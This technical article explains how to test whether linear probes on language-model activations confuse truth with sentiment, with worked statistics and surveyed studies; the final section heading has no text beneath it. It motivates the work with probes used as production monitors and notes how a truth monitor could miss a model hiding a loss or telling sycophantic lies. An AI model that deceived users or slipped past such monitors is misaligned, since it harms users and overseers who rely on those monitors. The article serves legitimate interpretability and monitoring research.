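# Cross-concept probe transfer: testing whether a language model keeps truth, sentiment and other concepts apart

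## Linear probes and the idea of testing them on another concept

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing the sentence. Researchers have trained probes for truth, sentiment, grammatical tense, morality and many other concepts. A cross-concept transfer test takes a probe trained on one concept and scores it on another. For example, it might test whether a truth probe can separate favourable restaurant reviews from unfavourable ones. If the model represents truth and favourability separately, and the probe detects only truth, the probe should do no better than chance on the reviews.

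The test matters because companies now use probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has put such probes into the public versions of its Gemini models. A probe costs very little to run because it uses numbers the model has already computed, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model could double the cost. A truth monitor would be attractive for the same reason. But if its score rose with pleasantness as well as truth, it would score "The tumour has spread to the liver" too low in an accurate medical summary, and fail to flag "Your savings are perfectly safe" from a model that is covering up a loss. A developer who tested the monitor only on neutral facts about geography would not discover this problem.

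### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its activation or hidden state. In Llama 3.3 70B, the Meta model used in the main experiments of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), each activation has 8,192 numbers. To get one activation per sentence, researchers pick a layer and either average the activations of all the tokens or take the last token's, which is the only one that can depend on the whole sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use the activation at the sentence's closing punctuation mark, after finding that changing the activations around it changed whether the model labelled the statement true.

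Training a probe takes labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark made theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", filling in right and wrong countries and labelling each sentence true or false. The probe itself is a list of weights, one for each component of the activation. It multiplies every component by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h

where h is the activation and w the weights. Training means choosing weights that give true sentences high scores and false sentences low ones. The language model does not change at any point. To check that the weights work on sentences the probe has not met, Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%.

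Each activation can also be treated as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. The probe's weights define a direction in that space, and the score measures how far along it a sentence lies. A concept direction is one along which examples with and without the concept differ. The hypothesis that models represent concepts this way is called the "linear representation hypothesis", and the success of linear probes gives it a good deal of support.

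### Three ways to choose the weights

The simplest way to build a linear probe for truth is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark call the result a mass-mean probe. This method needs no iterative training and ignores how widely the activations vary around each average.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects for that scatter. For example, if activations had only two components, and true sentences averaged (3, 5) and false ones (1, 3), the difference of means would be (2, 2), so both components would count equally. If the components varied independently among sentences with the same label, with variances of 1 and 4, linear discriminant analysis would divide each difference by the variance. This would give weights of (2, 0.5), so the noisier second component would count less. The two probes can therefore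 rank sentences differently, where a higher score means more likely to be true. For sentences at (3, 2) and (1, 5), the difference of means gives scores of 10 and 12, while linear discriminant analysis gives 7 and 4.5. In real activations the components also vary together, so the method uses the table of their variances and covariances, Σ, and the weights become Σ⁻¹ times the difference of means.

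To learn its weights, logistic regression turns each score into a probability that the sentence is true, compares that probability with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis converge to the same direction as the training data grows. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than components. A small constant keeps most of the correction for scatter, while a very large one makes the probe nearly identical to the difference of means. With so few examples, many sets of weights can separate the training sentences perfectly, and training moves a logistic probe towards the set that leaves the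 widest gap between the classes.

A transfer score depends on the type of probe as well as the model, so it helps to check which type an experiment used. Marks and Tegmark consider a model whose truth direction partly overlaps with the direction of another feature, and a dataset in which that feature varies independently of truth. The difference of means recovers the truth direction, while logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce interference from the other feature. When tested on that other feature, the difference-of-means probe would therefore tend to score further from chance than the logistic regression probe.

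### Scoring by rank

The usual score in this literature is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Say a truth probe gives three true sentences scores of 4, 2 and 1, and three false ones 3, 0 and −1. The true sentence scores higher in seven of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Flipping the sign of every weight would reverse the ranking and give 2/9, or about 0.22. A score well below 0.5 therefore means that the probe is picking up something related to the label but ranking it backwards.

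Google's *ROC and AUC*, a page of its machine-learning course, notes that AUROC does not depend on where one sets the threshold between "positive" and "negative". This is useful for testing transfer, because a threshold that suits one kind of text may not work on another. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a truth probe trained on plain sentences still ranked true statements above false ones when the same kind of statement appeared inside a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. But all its scores had shifted, so its accuracy at the old threshold could have been low even though it still separated true statements from false ones.

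### Running the test

With truth as concept A and sentiment as concept B, the procedure goes like this:

1. Collect sentences labelled true or false, and sentences labelled positive or negative. They may be separate collections or the same sentences with two labels each.
2. Run them all through the model and save the activations from the same layer and token position.
3. Train a probe on the truth labels, and confirm on held-out sentences that it can read truth.
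4. Freeze the weights. The probe gets no further training of any kind.
5. Use the frozen probe to score the sentiment sentences, and compute the AUROC against the *sentiment* labels.
6. Swap: train a new probe on sentiment, freeze it, and score it against the truth labels.

Testing each probe on the other's concept is useful because the two results can differ. A truth probe may partly track sentiment because of the sentences it was trained on, even if the sentiment probe does not track truth.

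Most published work doesn't test probes on other concepts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) notes that probing studies typically train one probe per concept and treat the concepts as independent. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did run this test in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences they generated from a grammar and labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They required each probe to be accurate on its own concept and at chance on all the others, and their probes met both requirements.

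A much more common experiment, also called transfer, keeps the concept the same and changes only the material. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and tested them on the meanings of Spanish words, where the probes got more than 95% right in the two larger Llama 2 models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The labels in these experiments are always true and false, and the desired result is a high score rather than the 0.5 hoped for in the cross-concept test.

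Researchers need both experiments because each can detect a flaw that the other misses. A probe that had only memorised which cities go with which countries would score at chance on restaurant reviews and so appear specific to truth, but it would fail on Spanish vocabulary. A probe that responded to a general sense that nothing is wrong might do well on cities, numbers and vocabulary, and only the reviews would show that it wasn't specific to truth.

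### Where a high score can come from

If the truth probe reaches 0.8 on sentiment, the model may represent the two concepts at least partly together, and there is some evidence that models do this. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model to support or oppose 175 statements of value, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the axis along which its activations varied most as the value axis. They then had the model judge simple facts about alphabetical order and derived a truth axis from those activations. The positions of the statements on the two axes correlated at 0.995. Pushing the activations along the value axis also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. But the model was making a judgement in all of these tasks, so the common axis could be something like a readiness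 to say yes. These results don't show whether a probe would find the same overlap when the model merely reads a sentence.

The overlap may also come from the training data. If most of the false sentences in the truth dataset happen to be gloomy, then gloom helps to predict falsehood, and the probe may give it weight. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept has its own components in the activation, fully separate from everything else, and these components alone sort the training examples perfectly. If an unrelated feature also lines up with the labels on the examples nearest the boundary, a classifier trained to maximize the gap between the two classes will put weight on that feature, because doing so widens the gap. A truth probe that gives weight to gloom in this way would score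 well on sentiment even in a model that keeps truth and sentiment entirely apart.

Correlated labels in the *test* data can also make a probe that reads only one concept appear to detect another. If the positive sentences in the sentiment set are also mostly true, a probe that reads only truth will rank them above the negative ones. Marks and Tegmark found a version of this when they trained a probe on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, so that it read probability, and tested it on truth. The probe was accurate on the Spanish vocabulary, where the truth of a statement and its probability as text correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be the less probable ones, as happens with many negations. A probe whose score changes sign from one dataset to the next is following the correlations in those datasets. A crossed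 design avoids this by including every combination of the two concepts in equal numbers. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, built one from 17 actions, ranging from vicious to saintly, by writing each action in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors.

A probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives this as the reason for control tasks, in which the labels are random. Words such as "not" and "never" appear in both false statements and bad reviews, so a probe that reacts to them could transfer from truth to sentiment without detecting either. The risk looks greatest in a model's early layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7 the dominant direction sorted affirmative statements correctly and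 negated ones backwards. It accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation, compared with roughly 0.1 for a direction that works on both. By the middle layers, the direction that works on both accounted for more.

More than one of these causes can be at work in a single score, and the AUROC alone cannot divide the credit among them.

### Why a score at chance can mislead

A result near 0.5 is weaker evidence than it seems that the model keeps two concepts apart, because a probe is a single direction and a concept can be represented along many. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth were almost useless for detecting sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to please the user. Yet one probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind, so there was a shared direction that the separate probes had missed. They also warn that good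 transfer does not rule out further directions specific to one domain.

The probe may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the second concept. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, even though the probes were meant to detect the same thing in both. If the truth sentences are eight words long and the reviews run to several paragraphs, a score of 0.5 may reflect the difference in length. A probe can also score at chance over the whole set because it ranks restaurant reviews correctly and film reviews backwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists "not encoded, because the probe scored low" among the conclusions that probing does not support.

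Even a sound finding that a probe performs at chance on another concept covers only what a probe can detect. Mueller and colleagues then steered the model by changing its activations along features tied to one concept at a time. Most of those features had looked specific to a single concept when the researchers only read them, but steering one often shifted several other concepts as well.

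## What a transfer score measures, worked through with numbers

A simple statistical model shows how large a transfer score each of these causes can produce. Suppose the activations of true sentences and those of false sentences each follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the centres of the two distributions differ by d_A. The activations of positive and negative sentences also follow normal distributions, whose centres differ by d_B. All four distributions have the same covariance matrix, Σ, and therefore the same shape.

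### From two clouds to a score

How well a probe with weights w ranks the examples depends on the gap between the two classes' average scores, compared with the scatter of scores within each class. That ratio is the separation:

separation = (w · d) / √(w · Σw)

A separation of 2 means that the average scores lie two standard deviations apart.

To get from there to the AUROC, take a random positive example and a random negative one, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is normally distributed around the gap between the averages. Its variance is the sum of the two classes' variances, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single class. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

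AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Separations of 0, 1, 2 and 4 give AUROCs of 0.5, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.998.

Linear discriminant analysis on the truth labels gives the weights Σ⁻¹d_A. Tested on truth, this probe has a separation of z_A = √(d_A · Σ⁻¹d_A), which is the largest that any linear probe can reach. When the same probe scores the sentiment sentences, the scatter is still z_A, but the gap becomes d_A · Σ⁻¹d_B. Writing z_B for the separation that sentiment's own best probe achieves, the result is:

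separation of B by A's probe = c × z_B, where c = (d_A · Σ⁻¹d_B) / (z_A × z_B)

The number c is the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes, which is the cosine of the angle between them after stretching and squeezing the space until the clouds are round. It is 1 when the probes then point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove both formulas in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*.

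The formulas require only the scores along the probe's direction to be normally distributed, not the whole cloud of activations. Ying and colleagues checked this on real activations and found the scores roughly normal in most cases. The clearest exceptions were in a dataset of sycophantic lies.

### A modest overlap can give a high score

In an invented example, truth has a separation of 2, sentiment has a separation of 4, and the Mahalanobis cosine between their probes is 0.3.

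- **Truth probe on sentiment:** 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, then 1.2 / √2 = 0.85, and Φ(0.85) = 0.80.
- **Sentiment probe on truth:** 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, then 0.6 / √2 = 0.42, and Φ(0.42) = 0.66.

A model can keep truth and sentiment largely separate and still produce a transfer score of 0.80. The cosine of 0.3 between the two probes corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to alignment. If we removed the truth probe's direction from the activations, a new sentiment probe would still reach a separation of 3.8 and an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.998 before.

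The two scores also differ, even though the overlap is the same in both directions. In the formula, the score depends on how well separated the *test* concept is, and sentiment is better separated than truth. The difference therefore doesn't show that the truth representation contains the sentiment one but not the other way round.

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained classifiers on one set of brain scans and tested them on another. Some had proposed theories about groups of neurons to explain why transfer worked better in one direction than the other. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated pairs of datasets with the same underlying pattern but different amounts of noise. Training on the noisier dataset and testing on the cleaner one gave better results than the reverse, by more than ten percentage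 points when the noise levels differed greatly. With only 32 training examples, the noisier data must also have produced worse weights, but the cleaner test set more than made up for that.

Running the calculation backwards corrects for the asymmetry. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a separation of 1.2, and dividing by sentiment's own separation of 4 gives 0.3. An AUROC of 0.66 corresponds to a separation of 0.6, and dividing by truth's own separation of 2 also gives 0.3. If the two results differ by more than sampling error, the model of equal clouds doesn't fit the data.

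This correction becomes unreliable when the test concept is almost perfectly separated, because AUROCs of 0.9999 and 1 are nearly equal but imply very different separations. Ying and colleagues estimated separations directly from the activations and got an average of 285 for ten truthfulness datasets in Llama 3.3 70B. With a separation of 285, a cosine of 0.005 would produce an AUROC of 0.84. The estimates are probably much too high, because they come from the same sentences used to fit the direction, and there were fewer sentences than components. Even so, when a concept is very easy to read, a tiny overlap can produce a high transfer score.

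Published values of the Mahalanobis cosine are usually larger than c. Ying and colleagues weight the two probes by the covariance of the whole test set, which includes the gap between its two classes as well as the scatter within them. In the example above, this version of the cosine is 0.58 from truth to sentiment and 0.41 from sentiment to truth. This version is useful because the AUROC rises almost linearly with it when the test concept's two classes are well separated, which explains the close fit that Ying and colleagues had measured in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The derivation of this relationship assumes that the reference probe, the one trained on the test concept, is close to the best possible one, so it doesn't apply to difference-of-means probes.

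### A high score with no overlap at all

Correlated labels can produce an even higher score when the two representations have nothing in common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that truth affects only the first component of the activation and sentiment only the second. The first component averages 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and the second averages 2 for positive sentences and −2 for negative ones. Each component has independent noise with a variance of 1, so the separations are still 2 and 4, but the cosine is now 0.

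In the training data, however, 65% of the true sentences and 35% of the false ones are positive, so the truth and sentiment labels have a correlation of 0.3.

For the difference-of-means probe, the first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2. On the second component, true sentences average 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × (−2) = 0.6 and false ones average −0.6, so the second weight is 1.2. The second weight isn't zero because the truth labels correlate with sentiment, so the probe's output depends partly on sentiment.

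If we now test the probe on sentences that differ in sentiment but all have the same truth value, the gap between positive and negative sentences is 1.2 × 4 = 4.8. The scatter is √(2² + 1.2²) = 2.33, so the separation is 4.8 / 2.33 = 2.06 and the AUROC is 0.93, which is higher than the 0.80 that came from real overlap.

A regression probe does much better, because it takes the scatter within each class into account. Among the true sentences, the second component varies both from noise and because some of the sentences are positive and others negative. Its variance is 1 + 3.64 = 4.64, and regression divides the second weight by this, which leaves 1.2 / 4.64 = 0.26. The gap on the sentiment test falls to 0.26 × 4 = 1.03, the scatter is 2.02, and the separation is 0.51. The AUROC is 0.64. (Linear discriminant analysis and least-squares regression both give exactly these weights, up to scale,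 and logistic regression comes out close to them.)

The same arithmetic for a probe trained on sentiment and tested on truth, with sentiment held fixed, gives lower scores:

| Type of probe | Truth to sentiment | Sentiment to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Regression | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The asymmetry has returned, again because sentiment is better separated. If sentiment were stronger still, the gap between the two types of probe would widen. The difference-of-means probe's score on sentiment would approach 1, while the regression probe's would level off at about 0.68.

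Holding truth fixed in the test data avoids a separate error that correlated labels there would cause. If the labels had the same correlation of 0.3 in the sentiment test set, a probe that reads only truth would score 0.63 on sentiment. Its score is 0.5 plus the correlation times the amount by which its AUROC on truth exceeds 0.5, which here is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.42. A crossed test set also removes this error, but truth then varies among the sentences being ranked and adds scatter, so the scores of 0.93 and 0.64 would fall to about 0.86 and 0.60.

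Simulations with more concepts show a similar effect. *ICON decomposition* (2026) estimated how much a simulated outcome depended on several concepts, some of which did not affect it but correlated with one that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant concepts, as estimated by linear probes, grew by a factor of 8 to 12. The effect may be weaker in real language models, since the probes Mueller and colleagues trained identified their concepts about equally well until the label correlation passed 0.5.

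### Why the best classifying direction can differ from the concept's own

A regression probe can transfer for a different reason, so these results don't justify always using regression. As Marks and Tegmark's example in the previous section showed, the probe tilts away from a concept's own direction to avoid interference from other features, and that tilt can point it towards a second concept.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The two classes average 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel. Both average 0 on the second, so that channel alone reveals nothing about the class. But noise that raises the first channel tends to lower the second, so a classifier can use the second channel to correct for noise in the first. Linear discriminant analysis gives the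 second channel twice the weight of the first, and the separation rises from 3.0 to 4.6.

Suppose the first channel's classes are true and false, and sentiment affects only the second channel, whose average differs by 1 between the two sentiment classes. The difference-of-means truth probe gives the second channel zero weight, so its AUROC on sentiment is 0.5. The discriminant probe has weights of (1, 2), so its gap on sentiment is 2. Its scatter is 0.65, which gives a separation of 3.1 and an AUROC of 0.99. The discriminant probe is the better truth classifier, but it also classifies sentiment very well, even though the labels are uncorrelated and the concepts affect different channels.

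The order reverses if the second concept shifts the channels by (1, −0.31), the direction in which this noise varies most. The difference-of-means probe then scores 0.76 and the discriminant probe 0.66. So neither type of probe is generally safer, and which one transfers more depends on the second concept's direction relative to the noise.

The formula for c counts all of this as overlap, because it measures the angle between the *probes* after adjusting for the noise. Two concepts can have a large Mahalanobis cosine even when their own directions are at right angles. The right quantity for checking whether a truth monitor will react to sentiment is c. The angle between the differences of means is more relevant to whether the model stores truth and sentiment along the same direction, provided the labels are independent.

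There is some evidence that the difference of means lies closer than logistic regression to the direction the model uses. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated the false statements as true as strongly as it does real true statements. With probes trained on sentences about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

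The simpler method, difference of means, also misses some concepts that are present. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that linear discriminant analysis beat it on held-out examples by 0.002 AUROC in 54 easy cases, but by 0.117 in 22 hard ones. Its failures clustered in a few concepts, including deception and causation. A difference-of-means probe that transfers poorly may therefore be a poor probe of its own concept.

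### Weight on a feature the probe does not need

In the correlated-labels example, the true and false clouds overlapped, so sentiment gave the probe useful extra evidence about truth. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues from the previous section shows that a probe can still use sentiment when truth is easy enough to read on its own, if the probe maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

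The proof assumes data centred on zero. It starts with a classifier that uses only the concept's own components and tilts it slightly towards the unrelated feature. Because that feature lines up with the labels of the examples nearest the boundary, the tilt moves those examples further from it. The tilt may bring other examples closer, but they started further away, so a small enough tilt always widens the margin.

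Four made-up sentences are enough to show it:

| Label | Truth component | Sentiment component |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.5 |
| True | 3 | −0.5 |
| False | −1 | −0.5 |
| False | −3 | 0.5 |

A probe with weights (1, 0) uses truth alone and classifies all four sentences correctly. The first and third sentences are nearest the boundary, at a distance of 1. With weights (1, 0.5), those two score 1.25 and −1.25. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, 1.12, puts them at a distance of 1.12. The other two are now 2.46 away instead of 3, but they are still farther than the nearest two, so they don't affect the margin. The second probe therefore has the wider margin and is selected, even though it classifies no more sentences correctly.

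Sentiment and truth are uncorrelated across these four sentences, since half of the true ones and half of the false ones have a positive sentiment component. A crossed design would therefore not have prevented the problem, which depends on the pattern among the few examples closest to the boundary. The difference of means, which uses all four sentences equally, gives weights of (4, 0) and ignores sentiment.

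The theorem also applies, at least approximately, to logistic regression, because it too ends up near the widest margin when there are fewer examples than components and no penalty on large weights. *Geometric Evolution Maps*, for instance, used 400 training examples with activations of 2,048 to 2,560 components. But the theorem shows only that the unwanted weight isn't zero, and it could be too small in a given experiment to affect the transfer score.

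Accuracy on the original concept won't reveal the problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear classifier probes often reached high accuracy on a concept while relying heavily on features that were only correlated with it.

### What to compare a score with

The same AUROC can arise in many ways, so interpreting it takes several comparisons. The most useful is with a probe trained directly on the test concept, which shows how high the score could have been. Marks and Tegmark trained logistic regression on each test set as an upper reference point of this kind. In the overlap example, the sentiment probe scored 0.66 on truth and a probe trained on truth would reach 0.92, which together imply a cosine of 0.3. If the probe trained on truth also reached only 0.66, the same transfer score would imply a cosine of 1, and the sentiment probe would capture everything about truth that a linear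 probe can.

Random directions show what AUROC a probe could get by chance. In a space with 8,192 equally important dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with any given probe. For a test concept with a separation of 4, this gives an AUROC of about 0.51 or 0.49, depending on the sign. But activations vary mostly along a few directions, and Ying and colleagues estimate that their data has fewer than 100 effective dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.1 and random directions would often score 0.61 or 0.39, so a transfer score of 0.6 would be unremarkable. To check whether a probe does better than chance, one can score the test set with a thousand random directions and see where the probe's AUROC ranks among theirs.

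Shuffling the *test* labels, rather than the training labels, shows how much the score varies by chance in a sample of that size. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, scores between about 0.42 and 0.58 are consistent with chance. *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and neural networks process images at different levels of abstraction, used a similar randomization test to judge transfer. A classifier for man-made versus natural objects transferred significantly from drawings to sketches, but not from photos to either.

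Shuffling the *training* labels and fitting a new probe shows what the whole procedure produces when there is no concept to learn. This detects, for example, a training method that always finds a direction near the one in which activations vary most. It doesn't detect correlated labels, because shuffling the truth labels also breaks their link with sentiment. In the correlated-labels example, the probe that scored 0.93 would score well above probes trained on shuffled labels, even though the model kept the two concepts entirely apart.

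To test for that, one can retrain the truth probe using only positive sentences, so that sentiment labels can't help it, and see whether the transfer score drops. Kumar and colleagues use this idea to define a "spuriousness score". They take the examples that go against the correlation, which here are true sentences with negative sentiment and false ones with positive sentiment. They then compare the original probe's accuracy on these examples with that of a probe trained on a single value of the other label, here sentiment. If the original gets 60% right and the retrained one 90%, the spuriousness score is 1 − 60/90, or about 0.33. A score of 0 means that the original probe is as accurate on these examples as the retrained one.

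## Truth and sentiment in the same model

A transfer test between truth and sentiment needs a dependable sentiment direction as well as a truth direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023) looked for one in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They used a template to generate short film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", in which the adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. They then recorded the activation at the adjective.

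They found the direction in five ways, including the difference of means and logistic regression. Two other methods used no labels: one sorted the activations into two clusters and took the line between their centres, and the other took the axis along which the activations varied most. The last, distributed alignment search, swapped activations between reviews along a trial direction and adjusted the direction until the swaps changed the model's output as much as possible. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the directions from the difference of means and logistic regression had a cosine of 0.99. The least similar pair of methods had a cosine of 0.73, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.03 with any of the five.

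The first layer's representations are still close to those of the individual words, so this agreement may reflect only word meanings. Negation is a better test of whether the model also uses context. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" starts with a negative sentiment score. Tigges and colleagues followed 27 examples like this and found that by the tenth layer the score had changed sign in 78% to 100% of them, depending on the method.

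They also tested whether the model uses the sentiment direction. They ran Pythia 1.4B on phrases from real film reviews and replaced only the part of the activation along that direction with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's classification 54% of the time with the direction from distributed alignment search, 17% of the time with the direction from difference of means or logistic regression, and less than 1% of the time with a random direction. Distributed alignment search has an advantage here because it is trained to find directions that have this effect. In Pythia 2.8B, removing its directions from every token at every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62% on reviews the model had originally classified correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

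Nearly half of that loss came from commas alone. The model seems to collect the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark that follows it. This is convenient for a transfer test because Marks and Tegmark also read truth at the closing punctuation mark.

Tigges and colleagues doubted that they had found a single universal sentiment direction and suspected it would split into more specific ones. They also found a separate direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Because positive and negative reviews are both charged, a truth probe that responded to emotional charge would score 0.5 at telling them apart, and the test would not detect the problem.

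### Pleasant events and approving words

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found that sentiment was easiest to detect in the middle layers of Meta's Llama models, and that the last token was not always the best one to use.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, compared good and bad news on the same subject with a neutral version. For example, one pair described acceptance and rejection by a PhD programme, and the neutral version described receiving an email from it. The score measured how strongly the model favoured replying with words like "congratulations" over words like "noted" or "sorry". In 69% to 85% of pairs, depending on the model, good news scored higher than the neutral version and bad news scored lower. If good news and bad news each had an independent 50% chance of moving the score in the expected direction, both would do so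 in only 25% of pairs, so the evidence is stronger than Venkatesh's chance rate of 50% suggests. However, most of the reply words counted as negative are neutral, such as "okay" and "fine", so the score may measure the tendency to congratulate more than sentiment.

Venkatesh also copied activations from the emotional versions into the neutral one, one layer at a time. Activations from the bad-news versions had their largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the model, and those from the good-news versions 53% to 66% of the way. If that holds for plain sentences, a probe trained at one layer could detect negative sentiment better than positive, or the reverse.

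"Sentiment" can also mean either approval or pleasantness. A reviewer who calls a film "harrowing and unforgettable" is approving of something unpleasant. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) separates the two by building one direction from emotions (joy, love, excitement and gratitude minus sadness, anger, fear and disgust) and another from texts with sentiment labels, then measuring the angle between them. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derived a pleasantness axis from short stories that evoke particular emotions. The axis correlated with a human-based reference at above 0.85 in seven of 14 language models. It also carried information about sentiment, as did other directions.

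### The nearest published evidence

No published experiment appears to have scored a truth probe on sentiment labels, or a sentiment probe on truth labels. Sadeghi and Becker could have run this test, since they derived truth directions from question-and-answer data and sentiment directions from Yelp reviews, at the same layer of the same three models. But they were studying whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for steering it. Mueller and colleagues tested sentiment probes on other concepts, but not on truth.

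The closest measurement comes from Lu and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.995 between positions on a value axis and positions on a truth axis. The axes were much less alike in direction, with a similarity of 0.64. This similarity is the correlation between the two axes' components, which is usually close to their cosine. Across the eight models they tested, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.80.

The correlation of 0.995 and the cosine of 0.64 can both be right. Suppose the activations for the true and false statements have a standard deviation of 10 along the truth axis and 1 in every other direction. Positions along an axis at a cosine of 0.64 to the truth axis would then correlate at 0.993 with positions along the truth axis, because nearly all the variation along that other axis comes from the truth axis. The correlation therefore shows that the value axis has some component along the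 truth axis, but the cosine is a better measure of how large that component is.

It is also doubtful that the second axis measures truth. Lu and colleagues read the activations at the point where the model was about to answer, and the axis seems to track what the model is about to say. Positions on the value axis predicted the models' own answers about alphabetical order with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in every model, while the AUROC for the correct answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.999. In Gemma 2 9B, which got only 51% of the questions right, the axis predicted the model's answers perfectly but the correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.71.

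Lu and colleagues also derived a pleasantness axis by asking the model to classify words as positive or negative. This axis correlated with the value axis at 0.964, but the words included "correct" and "incorrect", so some overlap between pleasantness and truth was built into the materials. They expect the shared axis to matter little when the model isn't taking a stance, which may be the case when it reads a plain sentence.

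### Directions made perpendicular

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained difference-of-means probes for truth, sentiment, toxicity and reasoning in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The truth examples were statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and other facts, and the sentiment examples were film reviews. Each probe had 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, with 20% held out for testing.

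| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 88.2% (layer 14) | 55.2% (layer 1) |
| Sentiment | 80.1% (layer 21) | 63.0% (layer 15) |
| Toxicity | 90.0% (layer 22) | 90.9% (layer 14) |
| Reasoning | 87.6% (layer 15) | 76.5% (layer 9) |

Each accuracy was measured at the layer chosen for that concept, roughly where the probe's score rose fastest. The truth probe in the Llama model is barely better than guessing, so we could learn almost nothing from its transfer score.

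The work was mainly about circuit tracing, which approximates parts of the model with simpler, more interpretable features and follows how they contribute to an output. Palit and colleagues traced contributions to the probe's score instead of to the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to Gemma's sentiment score lowered that score from 28 to −12 without changing the next word in any prompt. Removing the corresponding features for truth lowered the truth score from 42 to 30 and changed the next word in 25% of prompts. This is evidence that the model can represent a concept separately from the next word it produces, but it isn't evidence about whether truth and sentiment are separate from each other.

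The paper reports that the four concept directions are nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.069, and concludes that this is a property of the model rather than of the processing. But the processing had already included the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes directions perpendicular by subtracting from each one whatever it shares with those before it. For example, a truth direction of (1, 0) and a sentiment direction of (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. The procedure subtracts 0.8 times the truth direction from the sentiment direction, which leaves (0, 0.6) and makes the cosine 0. It would make any two directions perpendicular unless they were parallel, so a low cosine afterwards can't be evidence that the model keeps the concepts apart.

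The cosine between the uncorrected difference-of-means directions would have been useful, if both came from the same layer. If those directions were perpendicular, each probe would score about 0.5 on the other's data.

The paper's analysis of individual features gives one hint of overlap. Two features in Gemma raised the truth score and lowered the toxicity score, and the authors suggest that these features respond to neutral, factual language. If so, the truth probe partly measures tone. But toxicity isn't sentiment, and nobody has checked whether the same features affect the sentiment probe.

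### Why city facts and film reviews make a poor pair

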